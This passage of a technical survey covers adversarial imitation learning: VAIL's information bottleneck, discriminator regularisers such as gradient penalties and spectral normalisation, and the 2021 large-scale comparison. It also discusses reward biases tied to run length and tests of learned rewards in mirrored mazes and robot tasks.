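Here q(z|x) is the encoder's distribution for one input, and q(z) is the distribution of encodings over all inputs. If z is independent of x, the mutual information is zero. If x is a fair coin toss and z is an exact copy of it, the mutual information is one bit. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.

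Computing q(z) means averaging over every possible input, which is rarely practical. Peng and colleagues use a bound that Alemi and colleagues had introduced for ordinary classifiers in 2016. It replaces q(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), the standard normal, with mean 0 and variance 1. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from one distribution to another is the average of the log of their ratio. It is zero if they are identical and positive otherwise. The average KL divergence from the encoder's output to r is

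E[ KL( q(z|x) ‖ r(z) ) ] = I(X; Z) + KL( q(z) ‖ r(z) ).

The last term cannot be negative, so the left side is an upper bound on the mutual information. It is also easy to compute, because each number in the encoding contributes

½ ( μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ² ).

An encoding with mean 0 and variance 1 incurs no penalty and carries no information about the input. Moving the mean away from 0 or shrinking the variance makes the encoding more informative and increases the penalty.

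Training keeps the average cost within a budget, I_c. The discriminator minimises

classification loss + β × ( average cost − I_c ),

where β is the price of going over budget. After each update of the discriminator, the algorithm also updates the price:

β ← max( 0, β + α × ( average cost − I_c ) ).

The step size α is small, 0.00001 in the motion experiments. If the encoder uses too much information, β rises until compression outweighs accuracy, and if the encoder is below its limit, β falls. Peng and colleagues also tried fixed values of β on motion imitation. Small values gave the same results as plain GAIL, while large ones sped up early learning but gave worse final performance. The automatic update did best.

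### Why less than one bit prevents perfect classification

Each training batch contains equal numbers of the demonstrator's and the learner's samples, so the two labels are equally likely and the correct label contains one bit of information. A classifier that is always right needs that whole bit in z. Since z depends on the label only through x, it cannot contain more information about the label than about x. If the budget for information about x is below one bit, the classifier therefore cannot always be right.

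Peng and colleagues state the condition as I_c < 1. Their cost formula uses natural logarithms, so the threshold of 1 bit becomes 0.69 nats. All the budgets they report, from 0.05 to 0.5, are below it.

An encoding with a single number, z, shows what a limit of 0.5 nats allows. Suppose the encoder gives z a mean of +1 for every demonstrator sample and −1 for every learner sample, with variance 1 in both cases. Each encoding then uses ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats. The best classifier labels positive values of z "demonstrator" and is right whenever the noise does not move z across zero, which is 84% of the time.

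The encoder can improve accuracy at the same bound of 0.5 nats by shrinking the variance to 0.37 and moving the means in to +0.80 and −0.80. The means are then 1.3 standard deviations from zero instead of 1, and accuracy rises to about 90%. In the first design, the mutual information is only about 0.34 nats, well below the bound, because the two groups have a combined variance of 2, which does not match the standard normal. In the second design, the combined variance is 1. For any encoder, Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits accuracy at 0.5 nats to about 95%.

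In the motion experiments, which used a budget of 0.5, the discriminator's accuracy settled near 80%. GAIL's discriminator quickly became almost perfect, even with noise added to its inputs. With a noisy encoder but no budget, the discriminator improved more slowly but still became almost perfect, because the encoder could spread the means far enough apart to make the noise irrelevant.

Peng and colleagues also prove that a tight budget keeps the gradient from vanishing. They assume that the noise level is the same for all inputs and that every input stays within budget, whereas their algorithm controls only the average. The theorem concerns a generator that receives gradients directly through the discriminator. In imitation learning, a simulator separates the policy from the discriminator, so the policy receives only reward values. The theorem therefore supports using the bottleneck in imitation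 only by analogy.

VAIL computes the reward from the mean μ(x), without noise, and the mean can change with any detail of the input, so the budget also does not strictly limit how many details the reward depends on. During training, the bottleneck does limit how sharply the discriminator can separate samples, which tends to make the reward smoother.

### Better imitation of human motion

The main experiments trained a simulated humanoid with 34 degrees of freedom to copy five skills, each from one motion-capture clip of a human actor. Peng and colleagues measured the average difference in joint angle between the humanoid and the clip, in radians. If the humanoid fell, they recorded the maximum error, π, for the rest of the run, so a high average may reflect an early fall rather than the wrong style of movement. Some versions added a gradient penalty, which discourages the discriminator's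 output from changing steeply.

| Joint error in radians, mean of 3 runs | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| GAIL with gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| VAIL | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| VAIL with gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Hand-designed reward | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

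On the dance, the bottleneck cut GAIL's error from 1.31 radians (about 75 degrees) to 0.40 (about 23 degrees). A reward designed by hand for this kind of task reached 0.20. Peng and colleagues write that the hand-designed reward still outperforms the adversarial methods, but their combination of bottleneck and gradient penalty had a lower error than it did on the dance and the run. Simply adding noise to the inputs or to the last hidden layer helped much less than the bottleneck on most skills.

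The discriminator's design also mattered. It received a phase variable, which records how far through the clip the humanoid should be, and its weights changed with the phase. A reimplementation of an earlier adversarial method, with a more conventional discriminator, had an error of 2.61 on the dance, twice that of GAIL with the new design. The design does not explain VAIL's advantage over GAIL, because all the versions in the table except the hand-designed reward used it.

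These results show that the bottleneck helped to train policies. Every policy in the table learned while its discriminator was changing, and was scored in the same environment it trained in. The experiment did not freeze a reward and train a new policy on it.

### Retraining in mirrored mazes

Peng and colleagues ran that test with VAIRL, which gives AIRL's reward g and shaping function h a stochastic encoder each, so both depend on compressed encodings of the state. The one-bit argument does not fully apply here, because the discriminator also uses the policy's action probability π(a|s), which does not pass through an encoder.

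The first environment was Fu and colleagues' maze, here called the C-maze. The second, the S-maze, was larger and had two internal walls. The agent could observe its position and accelerate in any direction. The researchers learned a reward from demonstrations in each maze, froze it, and trained a new policy on it in a mirror image of that maze.

| Score in the mirrored maze, 5 runs | S-maze | C-maze |
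|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 153.2 | −5.1 |
| VAIRL with gradient penalty | 156.5 ± 5.6 | −9.18 ± 0.4 |
| VAIRL | 74.0 ± 38.7 | −10.0 ± 2.2 |
| VAIRL with β = 0 (noisy encoder, no budget) | 62.3 ± 33.2 | −25.5 ± 7.2 |
| AIRL with gradient penalty | −0.14 ± 0.3 | −9.14 ± 0.4 |
| AIRL | −0.2 ± 0.1 | −15.3 ± 7.8 |
| VAIL | 20.8 ± 39.7 | −65.6 ± 18.9 |
| GAIL | 1.0 ± 1.3 | −24.6 ± 7.2 |

In the S-maze, AIRL's reward was useless, but policies trained on the reward from VAIRL with a gradient penalty matched the demonstrator apart from random variation. When plotted, this VAIRL reward rises smoothly towards the goal.

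The rest of the table makes it hard to credit the information budget for that success. With β = 0, which leaves a noisy encoder and no budget, the S-maze score was already 62.3. Adding the budget raised it to 74.0, but with five runs and a spread this wide, the gain of 11.7 is about half its standard error and could easily be chance. Peng and colleagues argue that encoder noise cannot explain all of the improvement, because scores fell in both mazes when they removed the budget. The C-maze drop, from −10.0 to −25.5, supports their argument because it is well beyond random variation, but the S-maze drop adds almost no support.

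In the C-maze, however, a gradient penalty alone did as well as the bottleneck. Combining the two outperformed each alone only in the S-maze. The table doesn't include a noisy encoder with a gradient penalty but no budget, so it can't show whether the budget contributed to the best result.

VAIL's scores show that adding a bottleneck to an ordinary discriminator does not make it a reusable reward. In the C-maze, GAIL transferred much worse with the bottleneck than without it. In the S-maze, VAIL's average was higher than GAIL's, but one run scoring 100 and four scoring 1 would give the same mean and spread, so a single run could account for the difference. Transfer still seems to require separating reward from shaping, as AIRL does.

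The experiment has two further weaknesses. First, Peng and colleagues used different settings in the two mazes, with a budget of 0.5 in one and 0.05 in the other, and do not explain how they chose them. If they chose them by their scores in the mirrored mazes, those scores overstate how well the method would do in a new environment. Second, the paper gives the true reward as minus the distance to the goal, less a small penalty for acceleration. This can never be positive, but most of the S-maze scores are, so the S-maze must have used another reward or an offset that the paper leaves out. Scores can therefore be compared meaningfully within a column but not between the mazes.

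### What compression can and cannot remove

The bottleneck penalises all information in z, but only information that helps classification lowers the classification loss. It therefore pushes the encoder to drop details that do not help distinguish the demonstrator from the learner. For example, if a patch of floor in the camera images looks the same in both sets of recordings, encoding it increases the penalty without improving classification.

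Peng and colleagues' video experiment fits this account. They used images of 64 by 64 pixels to train a simulated two-legged character to run. VAIL succeeded, while GAIL and a reward based on pixel differences failed. The pixels that most influenced VAIL's discriminator formed coherent patches around the character, and those that most influenced GAIL's were more scattered. The demonstration was rendered from a simulated motion, so the backgrounds offered few misleading clues.

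Compression does not protect in this way against an accidental feature that predicts the label. Suppose someone films the cart demonstrations from the first section with a red poster on the wall, and the learner practises in a room without the poster. The poster identifies the demonstrator's images every time. A feature that matters, such as being close to the charger, might match the label 80% of the time. With the single-number encoder and a budget of 0.5 nats, encoding the poster gives about 90% accuracy and encoding closeness to the charger gives about 74%, so the bottleneck favours the poster. A tighter budget would make the discriminator less accurate, but encoding the poster would still give more accuracy for the same budget.

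Wen, Lin and colleagues documented a real case of this kind in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020), which studied behavioural cloning with several recent observations as input, such as the last few frames from a car's camera. A driver waiting at a red light brakes at every step until the light changes. A policy that infers the previous action from the frames and repeats it matches the driver at every step except the one when the light changes, but it never drives off. Earlier researchers had found that a longer history improved predictions on held-out demonstrations but made actual driving worse.

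To check for this copying, Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. On the simulated one-legged Hopper, the network's squared error was 0.0086 for the demonstrator and 0.0011 for the cloned policy, so the clone's actions were much easier to predict from its earlier ones. The clone was more predictable than the demonstrator on all six tasks.

They combined an information bottleneck with an adversary, which they trained to recover the previous action from the encoding while training the encoder to prevent this. The adversary also receives the correct current action, so the encoder only has to hide information about the previous action that the current one doesn't reveal. Otherwise, the encoder would have to discard information it needs, since the two actions are usually similar. This approach works only if the researchers can identify the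 accidental feature in advance.

Cetin and Celiktutan (2021), in *Domain-Robust Visual Imitation Learning with Mutual Information Constraints*, constrain the discriminator in a similar way. Their learner watches a demonstrator with a different body or in different surroundings, as in the poster example. They limit how much the encoding reveals about which of the two settings an image came from, rather than limiting all information about the image. The limit is just under one bit for the demonstrations and the learner's attempts. A limit of zero would be too strict because only the demonstrator's images show the task done well, so progress on the task also reveals the setting.

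They add a second limit, close to zero, on recordings from both settings in which nobody is attempting the task, such as random movements. Neither set shows more progress than the other, so any difference between the encodings must come from the setting. In the poster example, this would remove the poster but keep the charger. The method works only if such recordings are available and the two sets show equal progress.

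Theoretical work on classification supports combining compression with another source of information. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves that a bottleneck can exclude accidental features when training also requires the same predictor to work in several environments. The proof assumes, among other things, that the relevant features in the new environment stay within the range seen in training.

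Compression does not reliably remove potential shaping either. When several rewards explain the demonstrations equally well, a bottleneck tends to favour the one that needs the least information about the state. On Gleave and Toyer's chessboard, demonstrations cannot reveal an error that overvalues white squares and undervalues black ones. A bottleneck discourages this error because the encoding would have to include the colour of the square. But if the demonstrator's true reward was higher on white squares, the bottleneck would push training towards a reward without that difference, which fits the demonstrations just as well. Like Ng and Russell's penalty on large rewards, the bottleneck favours simple rewards, whether or not the true reward is simple.

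### A bottleneck for dialogue systems

*Variational Reward Estimator Bottleneck* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2020) applied VAIRL's design to systems that book hotels, restaurants and trains through conversation. An existing method, GDPL, used AIRL to learn a reward from human dialogues, but Park and colleagues found that its reward model often became too strong for the policy. Peng and colleagues had set out to correct the same imbalance. Park and colleagues added stochastic encoders to the reward model, with a limit on the information those encoders could pass on.

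They used MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,000 dialogues in seven domains, and tested the systems on two programs that simulate users. Each result is an average over 30 runs.

| | GDPL, first simulator | With bottleneck, first simulator | GDPL, second simulator | With bottleneck, second simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogues completed successfully (%) | 86.5 | 90.4 | 19.7 | 20.1 |
| Bookings that matched the request (%) | 83.90 | 90.87 | 36.21 | 44.93 |
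| Requested information supplied (F1 score) | 94.97 | 90.97 | 52.58 | 56.93 |

With both simulators, the bottleneck improved the matching of bookings. On the first, it also raised the success rate by 3.9 points, but the system supplied the requested information less well. On the second, the success rate rose by only 0.4 points, and it is unclear whether this difference is real because the paper gives no measure of spread between runs. Human operators had a success rate of 75.0% on the first simulator, lower than both systems, so this measure may not reflect the overall quality of a conversation.

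Park and colleagues describe their reward estimator as robust, but these scores measure policies trained alongside it. They did not freeze the reward and train a new policy, so the experiment is closer to the motion-imitation tests than to the maze tests. Their printed formula also adds the shaping function's value at the current state, whereas AIRL subtracts it. If the code did the same, the extra term would not be potential shaping, and AIRL's argument for discarding it would not apply.

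### Later results with VAIL, and other bottlenecks

*AMP*, a 2021 paper on adversarial motion priors, has the same first author as the bottleneck paper but does not use a bottleneck. It credits the bottleneck with substantially more realistic motions, but notes that the earlier method needed a phase variable and could imitate only one motion per policy. AMP trains a discriminator on a large collection of unlabelled clips and uses its output as a reward for moving in a natural style, alongside a separate reward for the task. It stabilises training with a gradient penalty and a loss that saturates less easily.

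Over-accurate discriminators remained a problem after those changes. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) repeated Arjovsky and Bottou's experiments on AMP. In one test, the researchers paused the policy's training but kept training the discriminator, to measure how much the reward changed while the behaviour stayed the same. They reported unstable and uneven rewards, and poor performance when the discriminator became perfect.

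VAIL remains a common baseline, but its later results are mixed. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with GAIL and other methods on six simulated robot tasks, with four runs each and the same policy settings for every adversarial method. VAIL beat GAIL on two tasks and did worse on four. Its success rate was 85% to GAIL's 28% at picking up a block with a robot arm, but 57% to GAIL's 93% at rotating a cube with a robot hand. VAIL was slightly behind GAIL on one of the two walking tasks and well behind on the other.

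Wan and colleagues also varied the starting and goal positions in the block task more widely than the demonstrations did. VAIL performed about as well at 1.25 times the original variation, but much worse beyond that. The performance of their own method, which replaces the discriminator with a generative model and also gives the learner example actions to copy, barely dropped. This experiment tests how well the policies generalise to new states, not how well the rewards do.

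VAIL did badly with very little demonstration data. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on six Atari games, using a tenth of the recording of a single life in each. VAIL averaged 0.37 times the demonstrator's score and beat the demonstrator in only one game. The paper's own method, which adds two bonuses for exploring unfamiliar situations to VAIL's reward, averaged 5.33 times the demonstrator's score. Without VAIL's reward, it still averaged 4.71 times. Most of the improvement therefore came from exploration. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exploration suits games where new situations tend to bring points.

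Other researchers have applied the bottleneck outside the discriminator. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* (2025) compresses the internal encoding of a cloned policy for robot manipulation, where there is no learned reward. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) applies the bottleneck to the demonstrator by withholding some information about the task. The demonstrator then has to search for a solution, and a policy cloned from the recordings can reuse that search behaviour on new variations of the task.

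The most recent work changes the data that the discriminator compares. *PDM* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, November 2026) still described early saturation of the discriminator as a problem for legged robots, and traced much of it to accidental features. Researchers usually convert human motion capture to fit a robot's body before training, which can make feet slide or sink into the ground. A real or simulated robot cannot reproduce these errors, so the discriminator can use them to recognise the reference motions however well the robot moves. As in the poster problem, a bottleneck would tend to preserve these errors because they predict the label well.

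They solve this by training a second policy that follows the human motion as closely as the simulated physics allows. The discriminator then compares the two policies' movements, which obey the same physics, and never receives the converted recordings. In simulation, the discriminator no longer saturated early, and the resulting policies ran on a real robot, which climbed obstacles and performed a flip on command. The experiments tested the robot's behaviour but did not train a new policy on the frozen discriminator.

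## Other regularisers and the large comparison of 2021

In one of Peng and colleagues' two mazes, a simple gradient penalty transferred as well as the information bottleneck. It is one of several simpler ways to stop a discriminator from separating the demonstrator and the learner too sharply. Researchers borrowed most of these methods from image generation or ordinary classification, and rarely compared them under equal conditions. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared seven of them, along with dozens of other design choices, by training more than 500,000 agents.

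### Seven ways to restrain a discriminator

A discriminator network computes an unrestricted number ℓ, called the logit, and converts it into a probability, D = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). AIRL's policy reward, log D − log(1 − D), equals ℓ, so any limit on ℓ also limits the reward.

The gradient penalty, which Gulrajani and colleagues introduced for image generators in 2017, adds this term to the discriminator's loss:

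λ ( ‖∇ℓ(x̂)‖ − k )².

Here ‖∇ℓ(x̂)‖ is the steepness of ℓ at x̂, a random point on the line between one of the demonstrator's samples and one of the learner's. Setting k to 0 discourages any slope, and setting it to 1 discourages slopes far from 1. The penalty acts only at the sampled points. Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2019), in *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, note that these points can shift during training and that computing the slopes takes extra time.

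Spectral normalisation limits the slope everywhere. It divides each of the network's weight matrices by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch an input. Two layers that stretch inputs by up to 3 and 4 times could together change the output by 12 when the input moves by 1. After normalisation, the output can change by at most 1, provided the functions between the layers do not stretch their inputs either:

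|ℓ(x₁) − ℓ(x₂)| ≤ ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. In Kurach and colleagues' image experiments, gradient penalties and spectral normalisation both beat an unregularised discriminator, though neither made training fully stable. Spectral normalisation was easier to tune, and in one comparison two attempts with it gave better images than six with a gradient penalty.

Mixup trains the discriminator only on blends of demonstrator and learner samples. A blend that is 70% demonstrator and 30% learner gets the target 0.7, so the discriminator's output has to change gradually between the two kinds of sample.

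The positive-unlabelled loss changes the labels instead. An ordinary discriminator learns to reject everything the learner does, including its successes. This loss assumes that a fraction η of the learner's data is as good as the demonstrator's:

η E_E[ −ln D ] + max( −β, E_π[ −ln(1 − D) ] − η E_E[ −ln(1 − D) ] ).

E_E and E_π are averages over the demonstrator's and the learner's data. The subtracted term removes the estimated share of good behaviour from the learner's "bad" examples, and β limits how negative the result can become. If the learner matches the demonstrator exactly, the best output is η instead of 0.5.

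The other three methods are simpler:

- Dropout switches off a random fraction of the network's inputs and hidden units at each training step, so the network cannot rely on any single detail.
- Weight decay shrinks all the weights towards zero at each update.
- An entropy bonus adds λ[ D ln D + (1 − D) ln(1 − D) ] to the loss. This term is lowest at D = 0.5, so it discourages confident answers.

A slope limit gives similar states similar rewards, which may help in states close to the recorded ones, but it does not determine which of several smooth rewards is correct. The corridor's shaping potential changes by only 1 per cell, so it is already smooth, and a constant reward is even smoother.

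### Regularising the policy with empowerment

Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, constrained the policy as well as the reward. They used empowerment, which measures how much an agent can influence what happens next:

Φ(s) = max I(a; s' | s).

Empowerment is the most information that the agent's action can carry about the next state. In the corridor, the two buttons always lead to different cells, so the empowerment of each cell is one bit. If the cart jams and neither button moves it, the empowerment is zero.

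Their method, EAIRL, keeps AIRL's discriminator but lets the reward depend on the action, and uses empowerment in place of AIRL's freely learned shaping function:

f(s,a,s') = r(s,a) + γΦ(s') − Φ(s).

A separate network, q(a|s,s'), learns to guess which action caused each move. Training then adjusts both Φ and the policy to reduce

| β log q(a|s,s') − log π(a|s) − Φ(s) |.

Qureshi and colleagues argue that this penalty improves the reward by drawing the policy towards states with more options and stopping it from narrowly copying the demonstrations. Their derivation drops the absolute value, which is valid only when the quantity inside is positive.

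They ran retraining tests on Fu and colleagues' disabled ant and altered maze.

| Mean score over 5 runs | Ordinary ant, policy trained alongside the reward | Disabled ant, new policy | Altered maze, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 935.1 | 432.7 | −4.98 |
| EAIRL | 641.1 | 348.4 | −7.01 |
| AIRL, state-only | 271.3 | 175.5 | −8.07 |
| AIRL, state and action | 645.9 | 46.1 | −19.28 |

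On the disabled ant, EAIRL's reward achieved 81% of the true reward's score. State-only AIRL achieved 41%, the same share as in Fu and colleagues' experiment. In the maze, EAIRL closed about a third of the gap between state-only AIRL and the true reward. Qureshi and colleagues attribute AIRL's weakness on the ant to the true reward's penalty for large torques, which a state-only reward cannot express. With AIRL's reward, the ant moved too aggressively and sometimes flipped over.

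The ranking of the two AIRL versions reverses between the first two columns. The version that includes actions imitated the ordinary ant more than twice as well as the state-only version, but its reward was far worse on the disabled ant. EAIRL's results are harder to compare across columns, because its empowerment penalty had a weight of 1 when learning rewards for transfer and 0.001 in the imitation test.

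It is unclear why EAIRL's reward transfers. If training reached AIRL's optimum under deterministic dynamics, f would equal the advantage, R + γV(s') − V(s), where R is the true reward. The learned reward would then be

r = R + γ[ V(s') − Φ(s') ] − [ V(s) − Φ(s) ].

This is still shaped by the old dynamics unless empowerment and value differ only by a constant. In the corridor, empowerment is the same in every cell, so it would remove none of the shaping. The benefit may come from the policy penalty instead, but Qureshi and colleagues did not test the penalty and the new shaping function separately.

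### Rewards that favour long or short runs

A learned reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour because of its sign. GAIL's reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative. The agent implicitly receives zero after a run ends, so it can gain by prolonging the run. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) illustrated this in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* with a three-state example that also fits the corridor.

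Suppose the demonstrator drives from cell 3 to cell 4 and then to the charger, while the learner goes back from cell 4 to cell 3 once before finishing. Moving right in cell 3 makes up half of both agents' actions, so the best discriminator outputs 0.5 for it. Moving right in cell 4 makes up half of the demonstrator's actions but a quarter of the learner's, so the output is 2/3. Moving left in cell 4 never appears in the demonstrations, so the output is 0. The corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour. Training the discriminator further would change these numbers but could never make the reward for a wasted step negative.

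Some researchers use log D as the reward instead. It is never positive, so it encourages agents to end a run quickly, even by falling over. AIRL's reward can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily tells the learner's behaviour apart from the expert's, so the learner gets mostly negative rewards. Agents may then learn to end runs early before they learn to imitate.

Because of this bias, an agent trained on a constant positive reward can appear competent on Hopper. Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent without demonstrations, using an untrained discriminator that always output 0.5. The agent reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and beat behavioural cloning.

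This also limits AIRL's guarantee that it recovers the reward up to a constant. Adding a constant to a reward is harmless if all runs last equally long, but if the agent can end a run, the constant can determine whether doing so gives a higher total reward.

Kostrikov and colleagues' solution was to add an absorbing state, which the agent enters when a run ends and never leaves. The discriminator learns a reward for this state as it does for any other. The final step's return becomes

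r(s_T, a_T) + γr(absorbing) + γ²r(absorbing) + …

If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for the absorbing state and the other rewards in the corridor stay the same, the direct route is now worth 69.7 and the detour 69.0, so finishing promptly earns the cart more reward. In tests on a simulated robot arm that had to finish quickly, GAIL's reward failed completely without absorbing states, even with 600 human demonstrations. With absorbing states, the agent soon learned to imitate.

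*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also reused old experience, which reduced the trial and error needed by a factor of about ten, and used a gradient penalty to limit overfitting. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that absorbing states have drawbacks, because engineers must add them to the environment and they make a task of limited length endless. Another solution is to make every run equally long. Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025), in *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, did this for MuJoCo tasks, but not for a set of small arcade games, where doing so made performance much worse.

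### Half a million agents

Orsini and colleagues used ten simulated tasks. Five involved walking or running, including Hopper and a humanoid. In the other five, a five-fingered hand had to reposition a pen, open a door or hammer a nail, with human and synthetic demonstrations treated as separate tasks for the door and the hammer. Each task had 11 demonstrations, from which they kept every twentieth state-action pair.

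They chose the settings for each agent at random, because the best value of one setting often depends on the others. They used a first round of more than 120,000 agents to identify clearly poor options, and drew most of their conclusions from a second round of more than 250,000. Each agent's score was its average true reward at ten points during training, so fast learners scored higher. They compared options by the 95th percentile score among the agents that used each one, which is roughly the best score a researcher could expect from 13 random attempts.

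Spectral normalisation did best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. Orsini and colleagues had not seen anyone use dropout or weight decay in adversarial imitation before. The ranking stayed the same when each regulariser had its own best settings. Those settings were unusually strong. For example, dropout worked best when it removed half of the inputs and three quarters of the hidden units.

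On the four easiest tasks (HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d and Ant), well-tuned agents performed excellently with no explicit regulariser. This contradicts *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis, 2020), which called a slope limit indispensable for methods that learn from stored experience. That paper tested the same four tasks and an easier one, but kept all other settings fixed.

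The learning rate may explain part of the disagreement. Without a regulariser, the discriminator worked best with a learning rate 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. The same was true with the positive-unlabelled loss and the entropy bonus, which change only the loss and not the network. Orsini and colleagues suspect that slow learning acts as a regulariser. If so, the discriminator still needs some regularisation on these tasks, but not necessarily a limit on its slope.

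The best regulariser sometimes also depended on whether the researchers had rescaled the inputs. One likely reason is that a slope limit applies per unit of input. Measuring a joint angle in degrees instead of radians makes the number for the same movement about 57 times larger, so the discriminator's output can change much more under the same limit.

The study also confirmed the reward bias. In five tasks, runs could end early and longer runs were usually better. GAIL's reward did much better than the alternatives on these tasks when no absorbing states were used, but this advantage disappeared when Orsini and colleagues added absorbing states.

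### Human demonstrations changed the results

Regularisation helped agents more with human demonstrations than with synthetic ones, as did smaller discriminators that learned more slowly. When Orsini and colleagues tuned the other settings, the positive-unlabelled loss worked better than spectral normalisation on both human tasks. GAIL's reward also worked better than AIRL's, which had been best on synthetic demonstrations. The discriminator did better without the demonstrator's actions as input.

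Human demonstrators may pause to think, and they sometimes fail. In these recordings they also chose when to stop, whereas the agent always had to act for 200 steps, so it may have been unable to match them exactly. Orsini and colleagues suggest that GAIL's reward works better with human demonstrations because the divergence it minimises has a maximum of ln 2, while AIRL's can be infinite if the agent visits a state that the demonstrator never does. They had human data for only two environments, so this explanation is tentative.

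The scores on the tasks with human demonstrations measure success at the task more than faithful copying. The best hammering agent scored 5.55 on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the demonstrations score 1.

### Imitation scores and reusable rewards

Spectral normalisation is a good default for imitation, but the study does not show that it produces rewards that transfer, because Orsini and colleagues scored every policy in the environment where it was trained and did not run a retraining test. They also left the information bottleneck out of the comparison.

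The best-performing settings are poorly suited to transfer. The best discriminator used both states and actions, and had neither AIRL's shaping term nor its correction for the policy's action probabilities. At convergence, its frozen reward would therefore be constant, like GAIL's. The shaping term made little difference to imitation, and the correction reduced scores, mainly because it worked badly with SAC. Orsini and colleagues acknowledge that AIRL introduced both to recover transferable rewards. Since the ranking of the two versions of AIRL reversed between imitation and transfer in Qureshi and colleagues' ant tests, the ranking of regularisers could also differ for transfer.

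### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Slope limits remain common. Chirra and colleagues use a gradient penalty by default, and *Unlocking the Potential of Soft Actor-Critic for Imitation Learning* (2025) uses one in robot locomotion to prevent overfitting to the reference motions. *Noise-Guided Transport for Imitation Learning* (2025) applies spectral normalisation to every linear layer. It reports that with this its method needs no gradient penalty, while every adversarial baseline that learns from stored experience needs one.

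Regularisation can still help other methods on the four easy tasks. *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026) added a regularisation term to the discriminator of a 2023 method that also learns from supplementary demonstrations. Scores rose by 3 to 6 points on all four tasks.

Smoothness can be harmful when the true reward has sharp boundaries. In traffic simulation, a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a collision. *DecompGAIL* (2025) found that gradient penalties slightly improved an older method, whose discriminator often reacted to irrelevant interactions between other cars. Adding the penalties to the paper's own method, which already dealt with that problem, slightly improved the cars' motion but reduced overall realism, because the discriminator became worse at detecting collisions and cars leaving the road.

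Other regularisers limit the size of the reward rather than its slope. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*, combine a penalty on the squared reward with one that keeps the policy close to a reference policy. They prove that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/K + 1/N, where K is the number of practice runs and N the number of demonstrations. Cutting the error tenfold takes about ten times as much data, compared with a hundred times as much at the more usual square-root rates. The theorem bounds the error on an objective that includes both penalties, so it does not guarantee the same rate for ordinary imitation. It also does not cover new policies trained on the learned reward.

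In *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation*, Han, Bao and colleagues (2025) kept using the learned reward after training. At each step, their agent simulates many short sequences of actions and favours those with the highest learned reward plus a learned estimate of later reward. They write that spectral normalisation "appeared to have improved" stability and performance, but they did not test this rigorously.

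They trained on four simulated drives that began within a metre of one point, then started the car anywhere in a 40-metre square. Their planner reached the goal from many more positions than GAIL's policy did. They also trained agents from a single recorded lap of a small real car. GAIL's policy strayed from the recorded path by 0.56 metres on average. A planner that used GAIL's reward, after some hand-tuning, strayed by 0.37 metres, and their full method by 0.17. GAIL's reward therefore contained useful information that its policy did not capture.

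When Han and colleagues removed the estimate of future reward, many simulated cars that started facing the wrong way drove at random and never returned to the demonstrated route. The simulated result therefore does not show that the learned reward generalises by itself.

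## Testing the learned reward without its training policy, from 2020

Most of the experiments described so far scored a policy that had trained alongside its reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, a 2020 paper by Adam Gleave and colleagues, shows that this score can be badly misleading. They ran AIRL with a state-only reward in Fu and colleagues' maze, and the policy that trained alongside the reward scored −5.43, close to the −5.19 average for policies trained on the true reward. When they froze the AIRL reward and trained new policies on it in the same maze, those policies averaged −27.3.

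By the end of the first policy's training, the learned reward had to be sensible only along that policy's usual route. A new policy starts by moving at random, so the reward must guide it from wherever it ends up. The result conflicts with Fu and colleagues' own test, in which new policies trained on state-only AIRL rewards reached the goal even in an altered maze. AIRL's training was slow and unstable in the 2020 experiment, and differences in implementation may explain the disagreement.

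### Looking inside the reward network

In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined reward networks directly. They trained the networks on the true reward for each move in an expert's runs, an easier problem than IRL, and still found strange computations in them.

Michaud and colleagues used saliency maps, which show how much a small change in each pixel would change the predicted reward. A map suggests which parts of an image matter but not how they matter. To learn how, they made counterfactual inputs, which are images edited by hand to show situations that might never occur.

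In one grid world, the goal appeared at random in either the top-left or bottom-right corner, and the agent earned 1 for moving onto it. The network received images from before and after each move. The correct rule is to find the goal in the "before" image and check whether the agent covers it in the "after" image. The saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the "after" image, so the network could not be following this rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it gave 1 whenever no goal was visible, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

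The edited images confirmed the guess. The output was close to 1 when the goal was deleted, although the agent had reached nothing. It was close to 0 instead of 1 when there were goals in both corners and the agent was on one of them, and well below 0 when there were many goals.

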